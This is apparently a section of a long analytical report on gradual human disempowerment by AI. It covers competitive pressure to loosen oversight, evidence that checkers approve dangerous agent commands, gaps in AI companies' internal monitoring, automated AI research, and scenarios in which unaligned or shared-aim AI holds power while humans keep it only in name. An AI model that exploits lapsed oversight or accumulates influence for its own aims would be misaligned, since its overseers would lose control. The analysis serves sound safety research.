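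Critch answered with a story in which an AI chief executive at first checks in regularly with the board, which corrects it. The board then notices that these meetings slow the company down, so it tells the AI to act without them more and more often. The AI follows its instructions throughout. It may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer that all the others stopped cutting back on meetings, but they fail to reach a deal.

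Christiano considers that AI still misaligned. The standard example of the problem alignment research tries to solve is an assistant who keeps its employer happy day to day while drifting further from what the employer wants. If the assistant would return the employer's property only under daily supervision, the fault lies with the assistant, not the lack of supervision. His *Another (outer) alignment failure story* resembles Critch's story in many ways, but it describes what he expects if alignment turns out to be hard.

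This disagreement is partly about words, because Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree. An AI that is 99.99% aligned could do fine on one decision and still go badly wrong over a million of them. But Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how much preserving human values would weaken an actor's competitive position. Christiano thought the effect would be very small. He gave the example of someone who reinvests 95% of their income when the average is 99%, and estimated that this person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income reinvested, the person's wealth grows about 6,900-fold, so their share falls by less than a third.

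Critch agreed that supporting people would be a very small burden in the long run, but he expected ruthlessness to have a larger advantage early on. He imagined two countries that both want to preserve human values. Inside one, a business culture focused mainly on efficiency develops and spreads too quietly for the leaders to negotiate over it. That country pulls ahead and the other copies it. Christiano asked why this culture would gain influence faster than people who cared about human flourishing but invested just as much. Critch replied that the easiest way to gain influence would often be to copy the ruthless culture or invest in it. Christiano pointed out that this explains how the culture spreads once it is ahead, but not how it got ahead.

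That gap remains in the argument, but Critch's worry doesn't require certainty. At the time, he saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually reduce their control over their technology until people died out, and at most about a 3% chance of a single takeover of the world.

### Assurance, speed and the size of the prize

Christiano and the sceptic defend "keeping people in charge" only in a narrow sense. In their version of B, the AI runs the organisation with most human oversight gone, but people keep some control because they still decide what the resources are ultimately for. According to *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an owner could compete by letting AI systems earn as much money as possible with no oversight at all, and then keep the money.

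The two sides disagree less about the speed of decisions than they seem to. The defender argued that once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for people to make a thoughtful decision cannot survive. The sceptic was willing to hand the decisions over to AI and cared about who gets to spend the profits.

Another participant compares two firms that each spend $10,000 a month. One pays a person $5,000 and runs five AI workers with the rest, while the other runs ten AI workers. If each AI worker does as much as the person, the first firm gets 40% less work for the same money. Investors will prefer the second firm, but in this example a person could still own it.

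Speed therefore gives actors a strong reason to loosen oversight, even on the optimists' assumptions. Whether they also lose control depends mostly on assurance, meaning the evidence that an AI system is aligned. The defender argued that it is irresponsible to trust even a perfectly aligned system without strong evidence, and that such evidence will probably be extremely expensive. A rival willing to release whatever seems aligned avoids that expense. The need for evidence is the best argument against the aligned-firm objection because, even if alignment has been solved, an owner who never checks can't tell an AI that will hand over the money from one that won't.

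The assumption about how much assurance slows growth matters more than the other two because it determines whether B can safely match A's speed. If A and B start level and assurance slows B as much as the lower savings rate does in Christiano's example, B still has 41% of the power when A has grown 10,000-fold. If the slowdown matches the slower growth in the table, B has 14% at that point. An actor could plausibly accept the first outcome but would be under great pressure to avoid the second. No one in these debates measured which is closer to the truth, so the evidence doesn't support a confident claim that careful actors must lose, or that they lose almost nothing.

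Any disadvantage from keeping people in charge is more dangerous when the winner takes all. In the sceptic's example, a month's delay cut B's chance of finishing first from 1/2 to 1/3. If shares of power mattered instead, and B stood still for four weeks while A grew by 5% a week, B would drop from 50% to 45% and could stay there. A software company can survive with a slightly smaller share, but an army can't safely fall behind if it expects the first side with a new weapon to disarm the other. The pressure to skip checks should therefore be strongest where a bad system would also do the most harm.

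Large actors can give up some competitiveness to keep people in charge. Another commenter on Critch's post observed that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced over $40 trillion a year, and China over $14 trillion. Powers of that size could accept much less effective AI in exchange for human oversight and still stay ahead of small countries and firms that went without it. They have much less room to do this if the other large power goes without oversight.

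## How far human oversight has loosened, and whether evenly

An actor can lose human oversight even without pressure from rivals. It may strictly require a person to check everything the AI does, and the checks may still become less thorough every year. As the AI improves, the checkers have less reason to look closely and get less practice at spotting errors.

### Why checkers stop checking

Suppose an insurer hires someone to check claims an AI has assessed. The insurer can't see how carefully the checker reads each file, so it pays a bonus for every file whose final result is right. A careful reading catches every mistake but takes effort the checker values at $1. If the AI is wrong in one file out of ten, a checker who approves everything unread still earns the bonus on 90% of files. Reading carefully raises that to 100%, so the checker will bother only if the bonus is at least $10.

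Suppose also that every mistake that gets through costs the insurer $5,000.

| The AI's error rate | Bonus needed per file | Average saving per file from careful reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $10 | $500 |
| 1 in 100 | $100 | $50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $5 |

When the error rate is one in a hundred, careful checking would cost the insurer $100 and save it $50, so the insurer gives up on it. This is wasteful, because the reading would have taken only a dollar's worth of effort.

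The example simplifies, with invented numbers, what Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they conclude that a rational firm may delay better AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or even prefer less reliable AI because it keeps people alert.

The insurer could plant false claims so that one file in ten contains a mistake. That would bring the bonus back to about $10, but the checker would spend time on claims that no customer made. The insurer could also fine the checker for missed mistakes, but at the lowest error rate the fine would have to be about $1,000, and few employees would agree to that. The example ignores that many people check carefully out of professional pride, though Knowledge at Wharton warns that such norms can't sustain attention on their own when AI rarely fails. It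 helps if the AI is predictably weak at certain tasks, since people then know where to look.

Even a well-paid checker has to be able to recognise a mistake, and that skill fades without use. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for how much work people must keep doing themselves to stay good at it:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here h is the smallest share of cases that people must work through, and π is the share in which the AI fails. φ is the rate at which a person gains skill from working through failures, and γ is the rate at which skill fades on cases left to the AI. Skill holds steady when the gains, φπh, equal the losses, γ(1 − h), and solving for h gives the formula. If φ is ten times γ, people must work through half of all cases when the AI fails one time in ten. When it fails one time in a hundred, they must work through 91%, so the organisation would get little use out of a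 very reliable AI.

The formula assumes that people learn only from the AI's failures. If checking a correct answer taught them a fifth as much as checking a failure, the two shares would be 26% and 32%. The required share would still rise as the AI improves, but an organisation could manage it. The result therefore depends heavily on how much people learn from checking correct answers. Randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), offer one discouraging sign. Developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they didn't work significantly faster.

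The design of AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, makes checking harder still. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the person supervising an agent is usually also using it to get work done. The agent produces plans, tool choices and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, spread over components that may change or disappear before the person looks. Permission requests are so frequent that people stop paying attention to what they are approving. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

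Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on other people's research, some of it preliminary, so their paper doesn't establish how large these effects are. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which careless approvals could reinforce careless work in the next system, because developers train AI partly on people's reactions to it.

### What people catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a controlled experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom an outside research company recruited to work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the research company replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused early in a session,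 but only about 5% did after fifty or more earlier requests.

These figures have limitations. The testers worked in a practice environment and had no project of their own to lose. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points and doesn't show the same person tiring. Anthropic also published the study to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which had done better than the testers. But real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, so there is little sign that they are much more suspicious than the testers were.

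The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. People evidently push back when asked about the direction of the work, but let the hundreds of small steps that carry it out go ahead with little scrutiny. The Atria Dawn researchers likewise kept the final say on goals while their agents did more between prompts.

Medicine shows a different kind of failure. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* summarises a study of several hundred radiologists, some of whom Alex Moehring and collaborators gave an AI diagnostic tool. The AI alone did better than about three-quarters of the radiologists, but those who could use it performed about the same, on average, as those who couldn't. They adjusted their assessments in response to the AI, but gave it too little weight and didn't account for its assessments often being based on the same evidence as their own.

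The software testers trusted the machine too much and the radiologists trusted it too little, so a person in the loop does not necessarily add judgement to what the AI gets right. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people can make both mistakes at once. Participants put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, but still gave the prediction too little weight. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones. Also showing people the AI's predictions added almost no benefit. On this evidence, some loosening of oversight sacrifices little accuracy, provided the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

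### How much people leave to the AI

The most detailed measurements of autonomy come from Anthropic's study of its own products, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, where a turn is one continuous stretch of work by the AI. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, although an interruption only helps if the person notices the problem in time.

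Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, then shortened somewhat as many new users arrived. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase in the longest turns was gradual and didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that people were giving more independence to AI they already had.

When customers build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks have some human involvement, but only 67% do in highly complex ones. Checking every step is least practical in long, difficult tasks, where a person would also find the most problems. Anthropic can't see whether someone reviews the finished work later, so the true figures may be higher.

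Anthropic says that by June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In August the company made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. It is also the default for Anthropic's own staff. Users who want to approve each action, which used to be the default, now have to choose that setting.

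AI companies are the actors most likely to gain power from loosening oversight, so the figures for their own research matter most. At Anthropic, people stepped in an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 but 3.3 times in December. Success on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so people may have stepped in less because the AI needed less correcting. Bodkin and colleagues report that by August 2026, Anthropic classed 26% of its research and development work as led by Claude, meaning that the AI completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

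Google's figures seem more conservative. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that some components of AI research were becoming automated while people remained involved.

OpenAI has published similar measures, according to Bodkin and colleagues, including how often a person had to intervene in tasks of different lengths. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another researcher there, who writes under the name roon, said that people now have to ask a second copy of the model to read what the first has produced, and recalled that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These are two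 people's impressions, but they bear on whether staff understand the work they approve, which Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of the published measures shows.

In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader makes the same complaint about ordinary businesses. When a recruiter picks from an AI-generated shortlist, a statistic on human involvement would count the choice as a human decision, although the AI had already ruled out the other applicants.

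### Whether the loosening is even

The large developers appear to be moving together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. AI's share of Google's new code was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Microsoft put its share at 20% to 30% for some projects in April 2025, and Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of that year, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*.

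These figures measure how much of the code AI writes, but oversight depends on how carefully people review it. A company where AI writes three-quarters of the code and engineers study every line has kept more oversight than one where AI writes half and nobody checks it. The companies' other figures aren't comparable either. AI leads 26% of the work at Anthropic, and 12% of Google's code changes needed no human steering, but this doesn't show that Anthropic has loosened oversight twice as much. A person still supervises and corrects the work that Claude leads, so much of it might belong with the 88% of Google's changes that did need steering.

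Open-source software allows a fairer comparison, because anyone can see who reviewed what. Developers propose a change in a "pull request", which others can examine before someone merges it into the shared code. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found that 55.7% of 230 merged changes by AI agents in May and June 2026 had a human reviewer. The share was 87.5% for the agent Cursor, 78.3% for GitHub Copilot and 33.3% for Claude Code. The sample averaged fewer than forty changes per agent, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the spread is wide. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) also found large differences, with Copilot's changes receiving 3.6 human reviews each on average and those by Devin and OpenAI's Codex typically getting one or two quick ones.

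Oversight varies a great deal within one trade, in the same months. Some of this variation must come from the kind of work people give each agent, since a corrected spelling mistake needs less scrutiny than a new login system. Still, it shows that rivals with access to much the same technology can end up with different levels of oversight.

Oversight of AI-written code is lower than oversight of human-written code by some measures but not by others. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 changes by agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them. But in projects that had changes by both agents and people, 29% of the agents' changes had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the people's. Among the reviewed changes, people alone had reviewed 8% of those by agents and 25% of those by people. AI took part in nearly all the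 other reviews of agents' changes.

The difference almost vanishes if one instead counts every change that any person helped to review. Duma and colleagues' counts work out at 30% of agent-written changes and 31% of human-written ones. However, about a quarter of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% of their comments on other people's changes.

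*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports a similarly small gap, with 34.5% of agents' changes and 30.5% of people's merged without human review in an average project. It also notes that such figures can hide the fact that the person who reviews an agent's change is often the one who asked for it. If the agent is that person's tool, they are reviewing their own work, and independent review has declined sharply. Bodkin and colleagues also found a decline over time in leading open-source AI projects, where people wrote fewer review comments per line as the amount of code grew. A developer may still read the code privately before submitting it, which none of these records would show.

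None of these studies compares leading developers with those trying to catch up, American developers with Chinese ones, or companies with armed forces. All six agents in Amplifying's sample come from American companies. The evidence can therefore show that oversight is loosening in software, but not whether it is loosening evenly among the actors whose balance of power is at stake.

There are reasons to expect oversight to loosen unevenly, but they point to different developers. The contracting paradox implies that careful checking should lapse first where AI makes the fewest mistakes, usually at the leading developer. The second-place developer has a stronger motive to skip checks to catch up, but its staff find more errors when they do check, which keeps them alert.

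Differences in AI speed could also lead actors with the same attitude to oversight to loosen it unevenly. Suppose a change takes four hours to write and one hour to review. Dropping the review cuts the total from five hours to four, making the work 1.25 times as fast. If AI reduces the writing to twelve minutes, dropping the review cuts the total from 72 minutes to 12, making the work six times as fast. Keeping a person in charge therefore slows the work proportionally more as the AI gets faster, even if the person's work hasn't changed. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes this problem among Claude Code's customers, for whom approving every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

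Armed forces are hard to place on the same scale. A software team merges changes every day and often learns quickly when one breaks something, but an army at peace seldom learns whether the officer who approves targets would have caught a wrong one. Requiring a person to approve each strike makes clear who is responsible, but not what share of wrong targets that person would refuse. The experiment with the 1,053 testers measured this share for programming. An army could measure its own by slipping false targets into exercises, though it would have good reasons to keep the result from its rivals.

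### Stronger models in private

Actors could also look equal because outsiders see only what they release. AI companies use new models internally before the public can, and Bodkin and colleagues give Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as examples. Rules that apply when a model goes on sale don't cover this internal use, even though some of the recent incidents involved models not yet public.

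Two companies could sell equally good products and both report that people approve 90% of their code changes, while one of them also has a much stronger unreleased model that runs experiments every night without supervision. Its competitors would see equal products and equal oversight, and conclude that neither company had an advantage. In the two-actor model, each side could match the other's step because it knew about it. Here the other company wouldn't know there was anything to match until the stronger model, or something built with it, came out.

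A company's automated monitoring can make up for some of the missing human attention, but it may also have gaps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that when outside researchers began their tests, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI said the same month, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, that it now monitors every such run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

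### When AI does the research

Loosening oversight equally could still upset the balance of power if one side gains more from it. The two-actor model was based on the assumption that equal autonomy leaves power shares unchanged. That assumption fails if there is a threshold beyond which AI can carry out AI research largely by itself, because whoever crosses it first starts to improve faster.

Suppose two developers follow identical rules on oversight, and each improves its AI by 5 points a month on some scale of ability. One is three months, or 15 points, ahead. At 100 points the AI takes over the research, and progress triples to 15 points a month. When the leader reaches 100, the follower is at 85 and needs three months to get there. By then the leader is at 145. The follower is still three months behind, but the gap in ability has grown from 15 points to 45. If progress keeps accelerating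 as the AI improves, the gap keeps widening, through the same kind of compounding that shrank team B's share.

Evidence on how close this threshold is has been changing quickly. Google's October report found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said a major factor in the lab's recent progress was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true if AI now does a lot of work that people or extra computing power would otherwise have done. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that such self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry.

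IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* reviews a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated research through international coordination. It finds empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but considers it much less clear how much automation would speed up gains in AI capabilities. If the speed-up were only a few per cent, the first developer to reach full automation would be hardly more powerful than the second. A large speed-up could turn a three-month lead into a decisive advantage, and the actors have to decide how much to automate before they know how large it will be. A statement from leading figures in the industry, which Clark reproduces, says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

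It may also be hard to tell when a developer has crossed a red line. In a survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, 14 of 25 AI researchers ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. But researchers doubted that anyone could define an effective red line for it, and one worried that a more concrete line would have less to do with the danger. A developer could stay under a limit on any particular measure, such as the share of experiments that AI runs alone, and still be improving much faster than its rivals.

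## Whether power held by organisations remains power held by people

Suppose each of the four countries still has a quarter of the power after twenty years of looser oversight. Each government is then safe from domination by the other three, but each country's people benefit only if they, or someone acting for them, still decide how their country uses its quarter.

### Copying whatever works

There is a good argument that people would still decide. It assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a comparable strategy that gives them about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) sets out this assumption in detail.

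The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In some symmetrical games, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use the same method. Christiano's version is only the claim that if a good strategy is open to the AI, an equally good one is open to people. It doesn't require them to watch the AI and imitate it.

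If people with aligned AI control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%, the people's resources can be divided into 99 parts, each as large as the unaligned AI's. If every part invests, builds and bargains as well as the unaligned AI does, there are in effect 100 equal players, and each can expect 1% of the eventual influence. People can therefore expect to keep 99%. By the same reasoning, people who started with half could expect to keep half.

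On this view, people lose very little if every actor loosens oversight equally. The ministers in the twenty-year story may approve almost nothing, but their AI gathers power as fast as any rival's and keeps that power available to them.

Christiano offered the assumption as a starting point for other arguments and listed eleven ways it could fail. The most obvious is that nobody solves alignment, which would leave people without a trustworthy AI that can think as well as the unaligned one. Another is that people are easier to kill than an AI, so an unaligned AI could threaten them with a pandemic or a famine and they couldn't make the same threat in return. People may also quarrel among themselves and stop acting as one coalition.

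Another problem is that people care about more than their influence over the distant future. If the AI devotes all of its 1% to gaining influence and people devote only a tenth of their 99%, the AI has 1% against people's 9.9%, and ends up with about 9% of the influence. Christiano regarded this as a one-time loss, some of which a majority could recover by taxing savers. But the loss would recur if people spent a larger share of their income than the AI did every year. If the AI's resources grew by 10% a year and people's by 1%, the AI's share would rise from 1% to 42% in fifty years.

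The computer engineer Wei Dai doubted that an AI could both defer to its users and compete well over the long run, because people make mistakes and an AI that respects their wishes will respect many of those mistakes too. Christiano replied that he had in mind wishes such as making money for the user and then ensuring "that I remain in control of that company and its profits". An AI can follow that instruction very skilfully. But he added to his list of failures that people may give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

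This addition matters a great deal for symmetric drift, where people hand over their influence themselves. In the 99% example, they lose it only if a competitor outperforms them. The assumption is also about "people" as a single group, so it would hold even if ten people owned the entire 99%.

### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues explain in the long version of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) how most people could lose influence over institutions that remain as powerful as ever. They call an institution aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. Part of this alignment comes from deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. They think a larger part comes from dependence. Institutions have needed people's work and cooperation, so they have had to keep people alive, reasonably skilled and willing to take part. The importance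 of this dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

In the United States, labour has received about 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and customers have money mainly because they are paid for their own work. If AI does the work, most people lose their income and their influence as customers over what companies produce. Their skills may decline even earlier, because few people will spend years learning a job they expect AI to take over. In a simplified projection in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task, so rising pay wouldn't prove that workers were safe.

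States have depended on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and officials, and obey the law. Governments that needed skilled workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights, and Kulveit and colleagues think such investment helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. Rulers have also needed the support of people who could refuse orders. Soldiers can decline to fire on a crowd, and officials can apply a harsh rule leniently. If AI patrols the streets, drafts the laws and produces most of the taxable income, the group whose support a ruler needs could shrink to a handful of people.

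Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on oil or other rents and depend less on their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should start taxing AI use now, before they lose the incentive to look after people who no longer work. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about the last two. Many Saudi and Omani citizens live comfortably but have little say in how their countries are governed, so these countries are a better precedent for prosperity without control than for poverty. Norway is a partial counterexample, because it was a democracy with broad taxation before it found oil and still is. That supports the case for acting early, although Norway still depends on its people's work.

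The argument about culture is more speculative. Customs, beliefs and stories have so far spread from person to person, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. If AI writes, recommends and increasingly consumes culture, an idea could spread without helping any human community survive. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder possibility, in which human culture flourishes but has little influence. They compare it to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live.

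Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the economy, the state and culture would keep one another in check, because a remedy in one can weaken people's control over another. If the state supports everyone who has lost a wage, it gains economic leverage over its citizens just as it stops needing their taxes. If it regulates AI-made culture to protect voters, it gains more influence over what they believe.

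People's influence could start to weaken while they are still involved in every task. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If the assistants shift a team's output away from what people working alone would have valued, but the team still wins contracts because it is faster, important work moves away from human values.

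### Owners and leaders

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that wages may disappear, but argues that the money would then go to the owners of capital, who are people. They could have AI invest for them, as venture capital funds do now. If AI systems earned wages, competition from new copies would push those wages down towards the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving the systems little to save. Governments could tax whatever remained at more than 50%. They could also give every citizen a sum to invest and let them spend only the interest, so that nobody's income would depend on a new decision each year.

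The critic expects people's spending to protect culture as well. AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money would still choose what to pay for. Those who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly, and others would copy people who did well.

The critic's case is strongest for leaders. A few dozen people direct the most powerful countries and AI companies. If alignment is solved, they can ask a truthful AI whether they are about to lose power, and they will want to know. They are few enough to negotiate, and they deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. The critic couldn't see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would end up powerless. Even in the worst case, they could wait in a bunker while their AI systems competed, and control the resources afterwards.

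The critic concluded that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or leave a few people with extreme power. The critic's rough guess, after only a couple of days on the paper, was that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Kulveit replied in the comments that owning capital is less secure than it sounds. Property rights exist only as long as a state enforces them, so a person who lives on investments or redistributed taxes depends on the state more than a worker does. A commenter who answered on Kulveit's behalf said that someone who loses their savings can still work, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. If nobody can earn a wage, a single confiscation could do permanent damage.

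The same commenter noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, so they were missing some of the largest gains. Another participant answered that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people. That seems right, but the rules would still help well-connected investors pull ahead of everyone else, so the example supports the critic's prediction of concentration.

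Kulveit also thought the critic had treated people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them. He cited anonymous Twitter accounts, run by very poor people in India and Pakistan, that often influence right-wing American debate. He believed they had affected the thinking of Elon Musk, who was more than ten million times richer. The critic replied that people will still control this influence because they will own the AI that produces culture. But the commenter who had answered for Kulveit asked why so many people already produce clickbait, making the point that an owner who is paid for attention may care little about how the content affects its audience.

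### Power in name and in fact

The disagreement over leaders was about whether those who kept formal power would also keep real power. Kulveit gave the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors collected customs for the king from about the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in the taxes and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he no longer decides how much they collect or how it is spent.

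Kulveit expects something similar to happen to presidents and chief executives, because the AI in a ministry will serve the ministry. If a government's AI is aligned to the state as an institution, leaders may just approve what it proposes. Aligning it to the president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would resist. The critic asked why leaders wouldn't notice that they were just approving proposals and change the AI's goals. The critic also asked why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people.

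In a separate discussion of the paper, Kulveit described what might happen if someone did ask an AI for help. The AI agrees that people are losing control and that only a massive reform of the government would prevent it. But it says it can't advise on destabilising the government, because its overseers are loyal to that government, and offers mental health advice instead. This AI is honest and follows its rules, but it doesn't help anyone regain control. A president, who may be able to change the rules, would be less likely to get this response than an ordinary citizen.

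A commenter on *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II was deposed. Later monarchs gave up what was left knowing what had happened to others. The monarchy is therefore good evidence that a title can outlast its power, but not that power can be lost without a fight. The commenter thought the closest parallel would be AI seizing some countries by force and the rest surrendering, which is a traditional AI takeover.

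The same commenter saw a better parallel in persuasion. Louis XVI's court read Voltaire, who was far wittier than the few humorists on the aristocracy's side, and some aristocrats sincerely came to believe they should have less power. AI could likewise persuade people to give up control. But the commenter doubted that wit would be scarce with so much AI. Even if defenders of human control funded only 1% of the AI producing content, they could probably make their content about as engaging as the other side's. This would help people who choose what they read, but not people whose AI chooses for them.

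### Most people, a few people or nobody

Three different outcomes are compatible with each of the four countries keeping its 25%.

| Who keeps control | Whom or what the AI in each country serves | What this outcome requires |
|---|---|---|
| Most people | Citizens, through votes, investments or AI that represents each of them | Rights and property that survive the end of wages and military service |
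| A few people | The owners and leaders who direct it | Aligned AI, and little need for anyone else's work or consent |
| Nobody | An organisation's own growth, or aims that no person holds | Leaders who lose, trade away or never use the power they hold on paper |

The mechanisms that Kulveit and colleagues describe make a strong case that most people could lose control. A government that doesn't need people to pay taxes or serve as soldiers can ignore them, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner intends. Strategy-stealing doesn't protect people who start without resources, because it only preserves the share of resources that each actor already has.

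The case that leaders and owners would also lose control is much weaker. They have every reason to protect their own position, as the sceptic in the debate about teams A and B argued. But a participant who defended the paper in the comments suggested that a leader might accept a bargain that gives them a hundred years of wealth and power, after which their AI acts without constraint. If some leaders accept, the others have to match the short-term power those leaders gain. Leaders might also lose control because they fail to agree on how to divide the gains from a deal that would benefit them all.

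The critic tried to write the most convincing version of this story and found it more plausible than expected. In it, about twenty leading AI companies operate in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their products. The AI doesn't seek power, but it uses more than 99% of what it produces for its own purposes. Anyone who refuses to use it falls behind. People begin to say that the AI's purposes are as good as theirs, and companies stop offering AI that says otherwise because offering it makes them look bad. Countries can't agree to stop because they can't check each other's AI. Any AI that did the checking would need checking itself, and no country wants a rival's AI to see its code and training data.

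This story depends on misaligned AI. When the critic tried to tell it with alignment solved, it was hard to explain why owners would give up their profits, because competition may make them give up oversight but not profits. The remaining explanation is that people come to want something else, or that nobody offers them an AI that would spend the money as they wish. The critic considered this coherent but not very likely.

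If alignment is solved, a balance of power among organisations probably ends with at least a few people in control. But everyone else could no longer resist them by withholding labour, and machines would have replaced the soldiers who might have refused an order. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Rule by a few people might meet that test for the rest of the population, although a new leader could still choose to share power, which would be impossible if no person had any.

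Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues includes only the feedback that makes the problem worse and leaves out strikes, political movements and open conflict. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, the expectation that AI will make people powerless could provoke a major conflict long before they lose power.

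This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. But Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect opposition to weaken. A state with AI surveillance and autonomous forces could predict unrest and stop it early. Resistance should therefore be most effective while governments and companies still depend on the people who resist.

### Rivals that rely on the same AI

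A balance of power also depends on the rivals' AI systems being separate. Suppose the four countries are considering a treaty with a clause that would quietly remove their ability to switch off certain systems. Each asks its AI to check the text, and each AI has a 10% chance of missing the problem. If the mistakes are independent, all four countries miss it once in 10,000 cases. That rises to one in ten if they use the same model and it makes the same mistake for all of them.

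Buying from different suppliers may not fully solve this, because models learn from much of the same text. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in later models' training data. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company. Sydney did little harm, but it shows that behaviour can spread between competitors' products without anyone intending it.

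Shared aims would be more serious than shared mistakes. In Christiano's 99% example, the unaligned AI is a separate competitor with 1% of the resources. If instead the AI running all four countries had the same unaligned aims in each, every country could still hold 25% of the power while people controlled very little of it.

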